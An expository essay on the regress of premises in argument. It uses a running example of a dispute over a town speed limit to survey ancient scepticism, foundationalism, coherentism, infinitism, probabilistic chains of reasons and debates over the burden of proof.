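# The Regress of Premises in Argument: Why Disputed Premises Need Further Arguments and Where Disputes End

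## Why a doubted premise needs an argument of its own

An argument persuades a person only if that person accepts its premises. If the person doubts one of them, the speaker has to support it with a further argument, whose premises the person can doubt in turn. This regress of premises is a problem in both the theory of knowledge and the study of argument. Ancient sceptics used it to attack the possibility of knowledge, and philosophers still disagree about where it stops and whether it has to. Aikin (2018) remarks in *Dialecticality and Deep Disagreement* that anyone who has dealt with a small child who keeps asking "why?" has met the regress.

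In philosophy, an argument is a collection of propositions (things that can be true or false), some of which a person offers as reasons for another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* opens with this definition. The reasons are the premises, and the claim they support is the conclusion. Aristotle's word for a premise was *protasis*. Robin Smith explains in the notes to a 1989 translation of Aristotle's *Prior Analytics* that in question-and-answer debate, a protasis was something a speaker put to an opponent for acceptance. The opponent could say no, and a skilled debater had to be able to build an argument from either reply.

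Suppose Ana wants her town to cut the speed limit on a road from 50 to 30 km/h. Her argument is short:

1. The cut would reduce serious injuries.
2. Fewer serious injuries are worth a minute's delay.
3. So the town should cut the limit.

An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so the claims themselves can be absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true.

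Ana's argument isn't strictly valid as stated, because the town might have another reason to leave the limit alone, such as the price of new signs. She means her second premise to cover such reasons. In full, the premise is that if the cut would reduce serious injuries, the town should make it, since a minute's delay is worth accepting. With that premise, the conclusion follows.

Ben, who lives on the same road, doubts the first premise. He isn't convinced that a new number on a sign would prevent any injuries, though he doesn't assert that the premise is false. He has no objection to the second premise.

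### What the argument has given Ben so far

Pryor writes in *What Is an Argument?* that we find an argument convincing if we accept its premises and think they lead to the conclusion, and not otherwise. Ben sees that Ana's conclusion follows, but he has accepted only that the town should lower the limit *if* doing so would reduce serious injuries. To reach the conclusion, he also needs the first premise, and so far his only reason to believe it is that Ana asserted it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such premises "linked", meaning that they support the conclusion only together. If Ana had added that a lower limit would make the road quieter, she would have given a separate line of support, which Ben's doubt about injuries would not have affected.

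Ben hasn't gained a reason to oppose the cut either. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and Pryor points out that finding the fault in it only removes one reason for believing that conclusion.

Modest doubts about separate premises also add up. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, observes that what follows from two beliefs is often less probable than either of them. Suppose Ben thought Ana's two premises were independent and each 70 per cent likely. The chance that both are true would then be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. Since the conclusion is true whenever both premises are, 49 per cent is the lowest probability he could consistently give it. He might have other grounds for a higher figure, but Ana's argument alone would not bring him to 50 per cent, even though he thinks each premise is more likely true than false.

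### Which claim to give up

So far Ben has only withheld agreement. He can also turn the argument round. Suppose the council has considered the same cut twice and rejected it both times, and Ben trusts the council enough to be sure that the town should leave the limit alone. Write P for "the cut would reduce serious injuries" and C for "the town should cut the limit". Ana reasons:

P; if P, then C; therefore C.

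Ben reasons:

not C; if P, then C; therefore not P.

Both arguments are valid, and they share a premise. Aristotle calls this manoeuvre "conversion" in the *Topics* and recommends it as the best training for debate. The arguer takes the opposite of the conclusion, adds the remaining premises, and so refutes a premise that the other side had granted. The second book of the *Prior Analytics* gives the underlying rule, that anyone who replaces the conclusion with its opposite and keeps one premise must reject the other.

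The validity of Ana's argument therefore rules out accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion, but it leaves open whether Ben should accept the conclusion or drop a premise. *The Normative Status of Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the philosopher Hartry Field's account, which describes the norm that comes with a valid argument as a ban on believing the premises while not believing the conclusion. Harman argued that reasoning is a way of changing one's view, and that it removes beliefs as well as adding them. Someone who believes P, and believes that if P then C, may find C so implausible that the sensible course is to stop believing either P or the conditional.

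This move is sometimes reasonable. The British philosopher G. E. Moore used it against sceptics, who argue from plausible-looking premises that people don't even know they have hands. Moore answered that he was more certain he had a hand than he was of any premise the sceptic could use. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, thinks Moore was right to reject the sceptic's premises, but adds that his reply doesn't yet show how to rebut the sceptic's argument. Ben is in a weaker position than Moore. His reversal commits him to a factual claim about traffic and injuries, which he reached by trusting the council, without looking at either. Whether he reasoned well depends on whether his grounds for "not C" are better than Ana's grounds for P, and so far neither of them has given any grounds for P.

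### The step that generates the regress

Ana now has to defend her first premise, and repeating it won't help. Suppose she tells Ben that serious injuries fell on a road in a neighbouring town after the same cut was made there. Her premise that the cut would reduce serious injuries is now the conclusion of a new argument, which rests on at least two premises of its own: that injuries did fall on the other road, and that what happened there would happen here. If Ben accepts both, the original argument succeeds, but he may instead ask how she knows that injuries fell.

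The proponent is the person who asserts and argues for a claim, and the challenger is the person who doubts it or asks for a reason. The proponent cannot use a premise to persuade the challenger while the challenger doubts it, so the proponent must argue for that premise. This further argument needs at least one new premise, since relying on the doubted one would assume what is in dispute. The challenger can doubt the new premise too. This step does not depend on the claim being about speed limits or on which premise came first, so it applies again to whatever the proponent offers next.

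The number of premises to defend can also grow each round. If every argument has two premises and Ben challenges all of them, there are four to defend after the second round and 1,024 after the tenth. But he can keep the regress going by challenging just one premise each round.

The word *can* matters here, because the step shows only that someone could always raise a further doubt, not that anyone will. *Understanding The Strategy Of Attacking Premises* (2006) makes this point against philosophers who would banish the question "How do you know?" on the ground that it leads to an infinite regress. No one can ask another person infinitely many questions, and the proponent may well say something the questioner agrees with. On this account, the question suspends the proponent's right to use the claim until the proponent has given the challenger adequate grounds for it.

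An endless series isn't a defect in itself, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to the next. The natural numbers form one, since every number has a successor, and hardly anyone worries about it. Ana's series looks more troubling because its earlier members depend on later ones. Her first premise needs something further before Ben will let her use it, whereas the number three doesn't depend on four.

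One might object that this concerns Ben and has little to do with the quality of Ana's argument. Richard Feldman, whom Aikin discusses, asks us to imagine an argument on a classroom blackboard. We can judge whether its premises are true and support its conclusion without knowing who was meant to read it. An argument in a newspaper surely also has some merit if its premises are true and support its conclusion, even if most readers have no good reason to believe the premises. Aikin agrees that an argument can have merits its audience fails to see, but holds that it doesn't fully succeed until the audience can accept it. That seems right. Ana's argument may be sound despite Ben's doubt, but it still doesn't give him a reason he can recognise as one.

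### Being justified and justifying to someone else

A series like the one between Ana and Ben can arise without a second person. Suppose Ana believes that the cut would reduce injuries because she believes that it did so elsewhere. The second belief can justify the first only if it is justified too. If its justification comes from a third belief, the third must also be justified, and so on. This is the *epistemic regress*, the series that arises if only justified beliefs can justify a belief. The *dialectical regress* arises when one person challenges each premise that another person offers, and the other defends it with further premises.

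Steup, in *Benign Infinity*, describes the difference as one between the reasons a person *has* and the reasons a person *gives* when challenged. A premise also has to meet a different test in each series. In the first, according to Aikin, a claim can justify another only if it is itself justified. In the second, a claim can serve as a premise only if both sides recognise it as acceptable. If Ana and Ben both believe a rumour that neither has any reason to believe, it could pass the second test but would fail the first.

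It is also possible to pass the first test and fail the second. Late one night a woman at her kitchen window sees her neighbour back his van into a parked car and drive away. The street lamp is on, her eyesight is good, and she has known the man for years. No camera covers the street, and nobody else saw the accident. In the morning the neighbour denies it, and the owner of the car, who trusts him, asks her how she knows. She says that she saw it. She can mention the lamp and her eyesight, but if the owner doubts that she was at the window at all, he has to take these on her word too. Her belief is justified because she saw the accident, but she cannot pass that experience on to him. Bronner (2013) states the general difficulty in *Assertions Only?*: "I cannot give you my perceptual states!"

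Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief like hers justified. Pryor holds that having the experience is enough, provided that nothing else she believes counts against it. Steup holds that she must also have evidence that experiences of this kind are a good guide to the truth, though her other experiences can supply it and she need not have formed any beliefs about the matter. If the owner's questions lead her to form such beliefs in the morning, it doesn't follow that her belief depended on them the night before. Neither view requires that she be able to convince the owner for her belief to be justified.

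Treating the two regresses as one can make knowledge seem impossible. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that anyone who offers a proof will be asked for a proof of that proof, and so on without end. Since no one can prove infinitely many things, he concluded that it is impossible to know even that some things are true. As Bronner points out, this argument moves from what a person can defend against endless questions to what a person can know. The woman at the window is a reason to distrust that move, although a determined sceptic would reply that she isn't justified either.

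A person's reasons for a belief may come to an end even if the reasons they can be asked to give in an argument do not. Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, holds that every assertion needs a defence when challenged, but he also accepts a foundationalist account of justified belief, on which some beliefs are justified without resting on others. Steup similarly thinks that a person's reasons end in experience, while the reasons they give to a challenger can go on without limit.

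### Doubting the link

So far Ben has only doubted whether claims are true, but he can also doubt whether they are relevant. Suppose Ana shows him the neighbouring town's records and he agrees that injuries there fell after the cut. He can still ask what that has to do with their own road. Bronner separates these two challenges as "Why think that's true?" and "Why think that's relevant?" Better records from the other town would help Ana answer only the first. To answer the second, she needs some reason to think the two roads are alike.

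Ana can add the likeness as a premise, as she did when she spelled out what she meant by "worth a minute's delay". Ben would then be doubting whether that premise is true, although he could still ask whether the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion. Many everyday arguments don't aim at validity. Their premises are meant to make the conclusion likely, as in Ana's appeal to the other town, so Ben can accept all her premises and reject the conclusion without contradicting himself.

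## The ways a chain of reasons can end

If Ben keeps asking for reasons, Ana has only three options. She can give new reasons without end, return to a claim she has already used, or stop at a claim for which she gives no reason. Greek philosophers knew these options by the fourth century BC, and all three look unsatisfactory.

### Aristotle and the sceptics

Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, describes two groups of opponents who agreed that the only way to know something is to demonstrate it, that is, to prove it from premises one already knows. One group concluded that nobody knows anything. They argued that if every premise needs a demonstration, the series is infinite and no one can get through it. If the series stops, its starting points are undemonstrated, and everything built on them is mere supposition. The other group thought people could demonstrate everything, because demonstrations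 can run in a circle.

Aristotle rejected the assumption the two groups shared. He agreed that nobody can go through infinitely many premises, and inferred that anyone who knows things by demonstration must know some premises without demonstration. Klein points out in *Infinitism* that this conclusion is conditional: if some knowledge comes from reasoning, some doesn't. A sceptic can accept that and deny that there is any knowledge of either kind. Aristotle also sketched where the starting points come from. Perception leaves memories, many memories of the same thing add up to experience, and science grows out of experience.

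Aristotle had two main objections to circular arguments. First, the premises of a demonstration have to be better known than its conclusion, but a circular argument uses a claim to support itself, and no claim can be better known than itself. Second, if A leads to B and B leads back to A, the argument shows only that if A is true, then A is true, which he calls "an easy way of proving anything". Ana would be arguing in a circle if she said that injuries will fall because the road engineer predicts it, and that Ben should trust the engineer because the prediction is right.

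Some five centuries later, Sextus Empiricus set out five "modes" in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, patterns of argument that lead a person to suspend judgement. He credits them to "later Sceptics". The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius names Agrippa as their inventor. *Five Modes of Scepticism* (Sienkiewicz 2013) reports that no other ancient text mentions Agrippa.

The process starts with disagreement, which Sextus argues arises over whatever anyone proposes. We should suspend judgement if nobody can settle the dispute, and if someone can, we may ask what will settle it. When the dispute is about something we perceive, appealing to another perception doesn't settle it, because that perception needs confirming too, and so on without end. Appealing to thought doesn't help either, because people also dispute what they know by thinking, and using perception to support thought would be circular.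 The mode of relativity adds that things look different to different observers in different circumstances. Klein thinks disagreement and relativity are Sextus's grounds for holding that no judgement is exempt from the demand for support, whether it rests on how things look or on what people generally believe.

The remaining mode is hypothesis, in which the arguer simply assumes something. Sextus replies that if Ana may assume that injuries would fall, Ben may equally assume that they wouldn't. He adds that if her assumption is false, everything she builds on it is unsound, and if it is true, she makes it look suspect by assuming it when she could have proved it. He also argues that if assuming something were a way of establishing it, she might as well assume her conclusion, that the town should cut the limit, without arguing for it.

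Philosophers now call the choice between regress, circle and bare assumption *Agrippa's trilemma*. *The Regress Problem* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) illustrates it with a man who believes there is a venomous snake under his bed because a neighbour has told him that one has escaped. He asks how the neighbour knows, then how the police know, then how the director of the zoo knows. A sceptic like Sextus would deny that the man can ever claim to know about the snake, but would still advise him to take his neighbour's word for it. The sceptics thought people could live well by appearances and custom, and more calmly than people who wanted certainty.

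Sienkiewicz argues that the sceptics couldn't consistently combine their modes into a single argument, because the combination needs theoretical assumptions and these sceptics claimed to have no theoretical beliefs. The claim that an endless series of reasons establishes nothing, for example, is surely theoretical. This objection is a problem for Sextus, but it doesn't help Ana much, because if she holds those assumptions herself, she can reach the sceptical conclusion on her own.

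### When an endless series does harm

Aristotle and Sextus assumed that an endless series of reasons supports nothing. This assumption needs an argument, because some endless series, such as the natural numbers, are harmless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a story about sugar to explain a worry about endless series other than chains of reasons. A woman borrows a bag of sugar from a neighbour, who borrowed it from someone else, and so on. If the chain is finite, however long, the last lender is left with one bag fewer, but if it is infinite, the woman gains a bag that nobody has lost. Those who think that one belief passes its justification on to another make the same complaint about an endless chain of reasons, that the justification doesn't come from anywhere.

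One answer, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Ricki Bliss's work on what existing things depend on, is that each step in such a chain explains what it was meant to explain. We know where every borrower got the sugar, but not why there is any sugar in the chain, which is a separate question. Graham Priest makes a similar point about an infinite row of objects, each of which is active if and only if the next one is. They could all be active, with each one's activity explained by its neighbour's, but they could also all be passive, and nothing in the row determines which. This seems to be a problem for beliefs too. If each belief in an endless chain is justified if and only if the next one is, the beliefs could all be justified or all be unjustified.

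The trouble arises only if a reason has to be justified to support the next claim, which Klein denies. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, one claim can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other probable enough. The first claim must also have a further reason behind it, but it doesn't get its status as a reason from that. Support would then be a relation between neighbouring claims, and no one would need to explain where it originally came from.

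### Stopping at a foundation

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without resting on other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs rest on these. In *Two Types of Foundationalism*, Alston (1976) gives the standard argument for this view. He pictures the support for a belief as a tree that branches from that belief to the beliefs it rests on, then to the beliefs those rest on, and so on. A branch can end in a belief that is justified without further beliefs, end in an unjustified belief, loop back to the start, or go on forever.

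An unjustified belief cannot justify the beliefs that rest on it. A loop shows only that the original belief is justified if it is justified, which leaves open whether it is. Alston admits that rejecting endless branches is his weakest step. He claims only that justification is clearly possible if the branches end in foundations, and not clearly possible if they never end.

Smithies (2014), in *Can Foundationalism Solve the Regress Problem?*, thinks that the regress ends in experience. In an example borrowed from Ernest Sosa, a man believes that he has a splitting headache but feels no pain, and believes that there is a cube of coal in front of him but seems to see a round white snowball. His beliefs might fit together perfectly, and he might have a further reason for every one of them, but they are plainly unjustified, so experience must make some difference to whether beliefs are justified.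 Smithies finds the case for foundations stronger for beliefs about one's own experience than for beliefs about the outside world, which may also depend on having reason to trust one's senses. For the woman at the kitchen window, the safest foundation would then be that she *seemed* to see her neighbour hit the car.

Klein objects that any such stopping point is either arbitrary or not a stopping point. Suppose a foundationalist stops at a belief because it has some special feature, such as coming from perception. We can ask whether beliefs with that feature are likely to be true. If the foundationalist says no, or doesn't know, stopping there is no less arbitrary than the choice of a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who holds that beliefs formed on a Wednesday need no reasons. If the foundationalist says yes, that is a reason for the belief, and the regress has continued.

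Alston answered this kind of objection by distinguishing being justified in a belief from being justified in thinking that one is justified. If the woman at the window claims that her belief is justified, she needs reasons for that further claim, such as the good light. She may well have them, but her belief about the accident doesn't rest on them.

Klein accepts the distinction for propositions in the abstract, but he thinks that once someone has raised the question and the believer has understood it, her right to go on believing is at issue and she needs an answer. Smithies concedes more to this line of thought than Alston did. Even if nobody can have justification for a belief without also having justification for thinking it justified, it doesn't follow that the belief rests on the thought about it. Smithies describes a man who knows that his wife is either at home or at work. He searches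 the house, doesn't find her, and concludes that she is at work. He could then validly argue that she isn't at home because she is at work, but this would be useless, since he only believes she is at work because he couldn't find her at home. Similarly, the believer's grounds for thinking her belief justified may come from whatever justified the belief in the first place.

This seems to defeat the charge that foundations are impossible, but it doesn't show that there are enough of them. Alston ended by suspecting that foundationalism would fail because there may be too few such beliefs to support everything else that people justifiably believe.

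### Support from a whole system

Coherentists deny that reasons form a line. In the version Laurence BonJour defended in 1985, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, because its members cohere, and a single belief is justified because it belongs to that system. This differs from the circle Aristotle attacked, in which two claims support each other.

The best argument for coherentism is that even simple observations seem to rely on background knowledge. In Wilfrid Sellars's version, as Smithies reports it, someone's report that a thing is green carries authority only if she recognises that her reports of this kind are reliable, so she must already know something general about herself and about the conditions in which people see colours well. Coherentism also matches how people often check a claim. If Ana is unsure of the neighbouring town's figures, she might compare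 them with hospital admissions and measurements of how fast people now drive there, without treating any of these as beyond question.

But a false story can also be coherent. Atkinson and Peijnenburg recall Bertrand Russell's example of Bishop Stubbs, a respectable man who died in his bed, but about whom one can easily construct a consistent and detailed set of claims in which he is hanged for murder. They also cite Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's 2003 proof that one system can be more coherent than another without being more likely to be true.

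A coherentist can respond that experience helps to justify beliefs, but only in combination with other justified beliefs. This would rule out the man with the imaginary headache, and perhaps the hanged bishop too. Smithies asks why experience could never justify a belief alone if it can help to justify one, though he admits that he can't prove the question has no good answer. Klein objects that if beliefs are justified because they belong to a coherent system, then belonging to one is just another special feature at which reasons stop, and we can ask whether it makes a belief likely to be true. The coherentist can't simply answer that it does, because the bishop's case suggests otherwise.

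### Reasons without end

Klein's own view is *infinitism*, on which a justified belief has an endless, non-repeating series of reasons behind it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg set out the two principles from which he argues: a claim may not appear among the reasons that support it, which excludes loops, and every reason must have a further reason available, which excludes a last reason.

The obvious objection is that nobody has an infinite number of reasons in mind or the time to give them. Klein replies that a reason can be available to someone who has never thought of it. Most people have never considered whether 366 + 71 = 437, but they can work it out if asked. He also holds that nobody has to finish the series. Giving a reason adds a kind of justification that the belief didn't have before, and a person needs to give only enough reasons for the situation. Each further reason makes the belief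 better justified, but the matter is never completely settled.

Klein doesn't work out how many reasons are enough. A reviewer asked him whether a belief can gain anything from a reason that came from an unreliable source and has no other support. Klein answers that it gains a little, though not enough for knowledge. That is hard to accept, because it would mean that Ana could slightly improve her case with a figure she had guessed.

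In *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, Turri argues that even on Klein's terms, a foundationalist does as well as an infinitist. Fran, a foundationalist, says that a tree on a golf course is an elm. Dan asks why, and she mentions its leaves, then their shape and texture, until she reaches a belief that she regards as a foundation. If a claim becomes more credible as the series of reasons for it gets longer, hers has become more credible too. That she would eventually stop counts against her only if we assume that reasons must be endless, which is what Klein set out to prove.

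Turri adds that an endless series can have a foundation. Fran sees that it is 2:05 and says that it is past 2:00. When Dan asks why she believes this, she says that it is past 2:04. If he keeps asking, she can say that it is past 2:04:30, then past 2:04:45, and so on, each time halving the gap to 2:05. She will never run out of reasons or repeat one, but every one of them is justified because she can see what time it is. Klein later moved towards a compromise, on which the context determines whether a belief counts as basic.

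### A chain of probabilities

The question so far has been whether an endless chain of reasons *could* support anything. In *Probabilistic Justification and the Regress Problem*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008) reject two foundationalist objections to endless chains in which each reason only makes the previous claim probable.

Call the original claim A₀, the reason for it A₁, the reason for that A₂, and so on. Suppose that every claim has probability α if the reason for it is true, and probability β if that reason is false:

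P(Aₙ | Aₙ₊₁) = α and P(Aₙ | not Aₙ₊₁) = β.

The probability of a claim is the sum of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

P(Aₙ) = αP(Aₙ₊₁) + β(1 − P(Aₙ₊₁)) = β + (α − β)P(Aₙ₊₁).

The same equation holds for Aₙ₊₁, so we can substitute it, and then do the same for the next claim. After n steps:

P(A₀) = β[1 + (α − β) + … + (α − β)ⁿ⁻¹] + (α − β)ⁿP(Aₙ).

If α − β is more than 0 and less than 1, the last term shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, and P(A₀) tends to β/(1 − α + β). With α = 0.99 and β = 0.04, the limit is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. The probability of the last claim in the chain matters less and less:

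| Steps back to the last claim | P(A₀) if that claim is certainly true | P(A₀) if it is certainly false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | less than 0.01 |

A link 50 steps back therefore keeps about 8 per cent of its influence. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". In an infinite chain no foundation is left, yet A₀ still has a definite probability. The online post *Conditionals All The Way Down* describes the same effect as a narrowing range. If we know nothing about A₁, P(A₀) could lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.99. Taking A₂ into account in the same way narrows the range to between 0.078 and about 0.98, and each further link narrows it more until only one value remains.

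The probability stays above zero because claims are sometimes true even when the reason given for them is false, and in this chain these small chances add up. If β were 0, no claim could be true unless the reason for it were true, and the probability would approach zero, as 0.99 does when multiplied by itself many times. The influence of distant reasons fades because the links are imperfect. If α were 1 and β were 0, every claim would be exactly as probable as the next one, and a doubt about a claim a thousand steps back would lower the probability of the first claim by the same amount.

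But α and β need support too. In the infinite chain, the 0.8 depends entirely on them. If β is 0.01 instead of 0.04, the limit falls to 0.5, so someone who doubts the conclusion can ask how anyone knows that β is 0.04. If the answer is that people have observed how often such claims are true when the reasons for them are false, those observations look very much like a foundation. If the answer is another endless chain of probabilities, that chain has its own α and β. The calculation shows that an endless chain can be consistent and needn't reduce every claim to probability zero, but it doesn't show that anyone is justified in using these values of α and β.

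### What Ana can say to Ben

Suppose Ana has reached the claim that injuries fell in the neighbouring town, and Ben doubts it. A foundationalist could say that her belief may be justified by a chain ending in what police officers saw when they filled in the accident reports. But Ben didn't see it, and if she argues that the officers were well placed to see, she gives him another premise to doubt. A coherentist might suggest showing how well her claim fits Ben's other beliefs. That could work, but his trust in the council may fit them equally well. Klein would have her keep giving reasons until she has given enough, but he doesn't say how many that is. Fading foundations don't help either, because Ben's doubt concerns a reason only one step behind her premise about injuries. With the values of α and β used above, such a reason has 95 per cent of its possible influence on the premise.

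Alston explains why theories of justified belief help so little here. A foundation can end the regress of *being* justified but not the regress of *showing*, because showing something always takes further grounds. Ana could try to show that she is justified in believing her foundation, but that would take another argument with its own grounds. If she had to be able to show every ground she used, she could never show anything.

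Alston therefore proposes the weaker requirement that, to show something to a doubter, she must be able to show any of her grounds that the audience really doubts. This is more useful to her because it concerns what Ben doubts rather than how her own beliefs are arranged. If he suspects that the neighbouring town changed how it counts injuries, she has to show that it didn't. If he has no doubts about the counting, she can rely on the figures, even though he *could* have asked her to defend them. The requirement doesn't settle how she can tell a real doubt from a "why?" that Ben asks out of habit, or whether she owes him an answer if he has no real doubt.

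## Whether a bare "why?" obliges a speaker to answer

Suppose Ana says that serious injuries fell in the neighbouring town, and Ben asks why she thinks so. If he adds that the town has changed how it counts injuries, he gives a reason to doubt her claim, and she clearly has something to answer. Philosophers disagree about whether she owes him a reply if he asks without giving any reason for doubt, which is called a *bare challenge*.

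*Dialectical egalitarians* hold that a speaker must defend or withdraw any asserted claim that someone challenges. This duty is called the *burden of proof*. *Dialectical foundationalists* hold that, for some asserted claims, a bare challenge does not impose it. Rescorla, who introduced both names, is an egalitarian. Bronner reports that Rescorla also counts the ancient sceptics, Klein, and the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst as egalitarians. Rescorla's *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009) lists Jonathan Adler, Robert Brandom, Adam Leite and Michael Williams as foundationalists.

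### Claims that seem too basic to defend

Philosophers have proposed eight kinds of claim that need no defence against a bare challenge:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Reports of one's own state of mind | "I feel happy." |
| Reports of what one perceives | "I see a ship." |
| Facts about one's own life | "I have never been to Tasmania." |
| Reports of one's immediate surroundings | "The armchair in front of me is burning." |
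| Basic knowledge in one's own community | "The Earth is flat", where everyone believes it |
| Things that people everywhere know | "The sky is blue by day." |
| Truths that follow from what a word means | "All kangaroos are animals." |
| Simple truths of logic and mathematics | "1 − 1 = 0." |

A claim could be exempt and still be false, as the flat Earth example shows. Ana's claim about injuries isn't on the list, but "I have lived on this road for ten years" would be.

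Foundationalists argue that such claims are exempt because it seems absurd to demand support for them. Rhode (2023), in *The Burden of Proof upon Metaphysical Methods*, rejects this argument and the others that foundationalists and their egalitarian opponents have offered. Egalitarians deny that the demand is out of place, so calling it absurd assumes what is in dispute. An egalitarian who had to defend "1 − 1 = 0" could say that one less one is none, and look for another reason if the challenger persisted. Egalitarians also assume what is in dispute if they call their opponents dogmatic, since foundationalists think a little dogmatism about basic claims is acceptable.

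The absurdity may also come from the question's bad timing. A guest who asks why the host thinks the armchair is burning wastes time they both need for putting out the fire. That doesn't show that the claim needs no defence.

### Williams's default-and-challenge model

Cíntora and Ornelas (2013) explain in *Trading one Kind of Dogmatism for Another* that Williams thinks the sceptic's endless questions depend on a particular picture of justification, which he calls *prior grounding*. On this picture, people must earn the right to a belief by believing responsibly, which requires having adequate evidence and using it properly. Anyone who claims to know something can then be asked for evidence, then for evidence supporting that evidence, while the challenger never has to justify the challenge.

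Williams proposes a different starting point, which he compares to treating an accused person as innocent until someone proves otherwise. It works in three steps:

1. A speaker begins with a *default entitlement*, which is permission to rely on a claim without defending it until someone gives a reason for doubt.
2. A challenger has to point to a reasonable and relevant way in which the speaker could be wrong. This can be evidence that the claim is false, or a ground for suspecting that the speaker reached it in an unreliable way.
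3. The speaker must then answer the challenge to keep the entitlement.

Someone who claims to know something commits herself to having reached that belief reliably, but not to having already shown that she did. On this model, Ben's "why?" doesn't yet oblige Ana to do anything. She would have to respond if he said that hospital admissions there had risen, which would be evidence that her claim is false, or that the town had changed how it counted, which would make her source unreliable. Ben needs some beliefs of his own to make either challenge. Williams thinks every challenge requires some beliefs, because an inquiry that took nothing for granted would not be an inquiry.

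Cíntora and Ornelas object that "default entitlement" is a euphemism for unjustified dogma. They argue that passing the burden to the challenger gives nobody a reason to think the claim is true, so Williams has chosen the option Sextus called hypothesis. They also fear relativism, since a community of creationists could treat revelation as a reliable source by default and dismiss every challenge to it as unreasonable.

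One reply is that a default entitlement, unlike a bare assumption, lapses when someone produces a good reason against it. Cíntora and Ornelas doubt that every claim could be open to challenge in this way. Their example is the claim that all claims are open to criticism. This claim implies that it is itself open to criticism, and a successful argument against that implication would confirm it. Even if their argument works, it protects only a peculiar claim about criticism, and Ana's claim about injuries remains as open to challenge as before.

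The creationists are a harder case for Williams. He can say that calling a challenge unreasonable doesn't make it so, and that their beliefs still have to come from a reliable source. But someone has to judge which possibilities of error are relevant, and people who disagree about evolution will probably disagree about that too. The model seems to work best when both sides already agree on what would count as a reason for doubt.

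Cíntora and Ornelas also take up a case from the philosopher Crispin Wright. You are in a drug trial in which half the participants have taken a pill that distorts colour vision, and you don't know whether you are one of them. You see a wall that looks red. You have as much reason to trust your eyes as to distrust them, so you shouldn't conclude that the wall is red. They infer that someone with no evidence about their eyesight shouldn't draw the conclusion either. This inference seems hasty. Knowing that half the participants have taken the pill gives you a ground for suspecting that your eyes are unreliable, which Williams can count as a proper challenge, but most people looking at a wall have no such ground.

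### Having evidence and giving it

The charge of dogma is also somewhat weaker once we separate two duties that "burden of proof" can refer to. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish a duty to *possess* enough evidence for one's view from a duty to *provide* it in a discussion. If someone remarks that dinosaurs are extinct, a listener normally shouldn't ask for evidence, but a listener who denies it can expect to be asked why. This arrangement saves everyone effort, even when their only aim is the truth. It doesn't follow that anyone may believe dinosaurs are extinct without having evidence.

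The distinction between having evidence and providing it may also settle a disagreement about how common one-sided burdens of proof are. Dare and Kingsbury's *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) treats them as exceptions and holds that everyone in a reasoned discussion generally owes reasons for their claims. Aijaz and colleagues agree if the claim is about having evidence, but think one-sided duties to provide it are common and useful.

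So a default entitlement needn't be arbitrary. Ana may have the neighbouring town's records in her bag and not need to take them out until Ben says what worries him. But this defence doesn't cover a speaker who has no evidence, and Cíntora and Ornelas read Williams as allowing such a speaker a default entitlement too.

### The persistent challenger

If some claims need no defence, foundationalists should be able to say which ones. In *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, Perrine raises this problem for Leite with the example of a persistent questioner who asks for a reason for every reason and never gives any ground for doubt. Perrine and Leite agree that the questioner's behaviour is inappropriate at some point, but Leite has to explain when.

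Leite holds that a challenger should stop at a *terminating claim*, one that the speaker correctly and responsibly believes there is no reason to doubt. This condition is demanding because there must be no fact, even an unnoticed one, that counts against the claim or the way the speaker reached it. In Leite's example, a woman says that her sister is unhappy with her job. When her spouse asks why she thinks so, she says that her mother has just told her on the phone. The spouse then asks why she thinks it was her mother. Leite finds the first question appropriate and the second ridiculous.

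Perrine points out that both of the woman's claims could easily meet Leite's condition. Suppose the sister is unhappy, the mother is honest, and there is no evidence to the contrary. The claim about the sister would then be a terminating claim, so the spouse shouldn't have asked even the first question. Leite says in a footnote that the example need not be understood this way.

Perrine therefore adds a case with the details specified. Someone has carefully studied their home state's tax law and correctly concludes that houses built between 1962 and 1975 don't qualify for certain tax breaks. They have no reason to doubt this, and no such reason exists. A friend filling in a tax return can still sensibly ask how they know.

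This objection seems right, and it suggests where Leite's account goes wrong. Leite looks at how good the speaker's grounds are, but the friend's question is sensible because of the friend's situation. He is about to rely on the claim and can't tell how carefully anyone has studied the law. The spouse presumably has no doubt that the woman can recognise her mother's voice. If this is the difference, Ana can't tell just by examining her own evidence whether she needs to answer Ben.

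### Rescorla's defence of answering

Egalitarians don't need a rule for when questions must stop, but foundationalists object that this leaves speakers facing an endless regress. Rescorla thinks the regress is harmless because it arises only if the challenger never tires, and few people are like that. If Ana meets such a person, she will fail to convince them. But Rescorla is still a foundationalist about belief, so he doesn't think this failure makes her belief unjustified. Inusah (2020), in *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics*, responds instead by proposing infinitism as a theory of such exchanges, provided it takes their social context into account.

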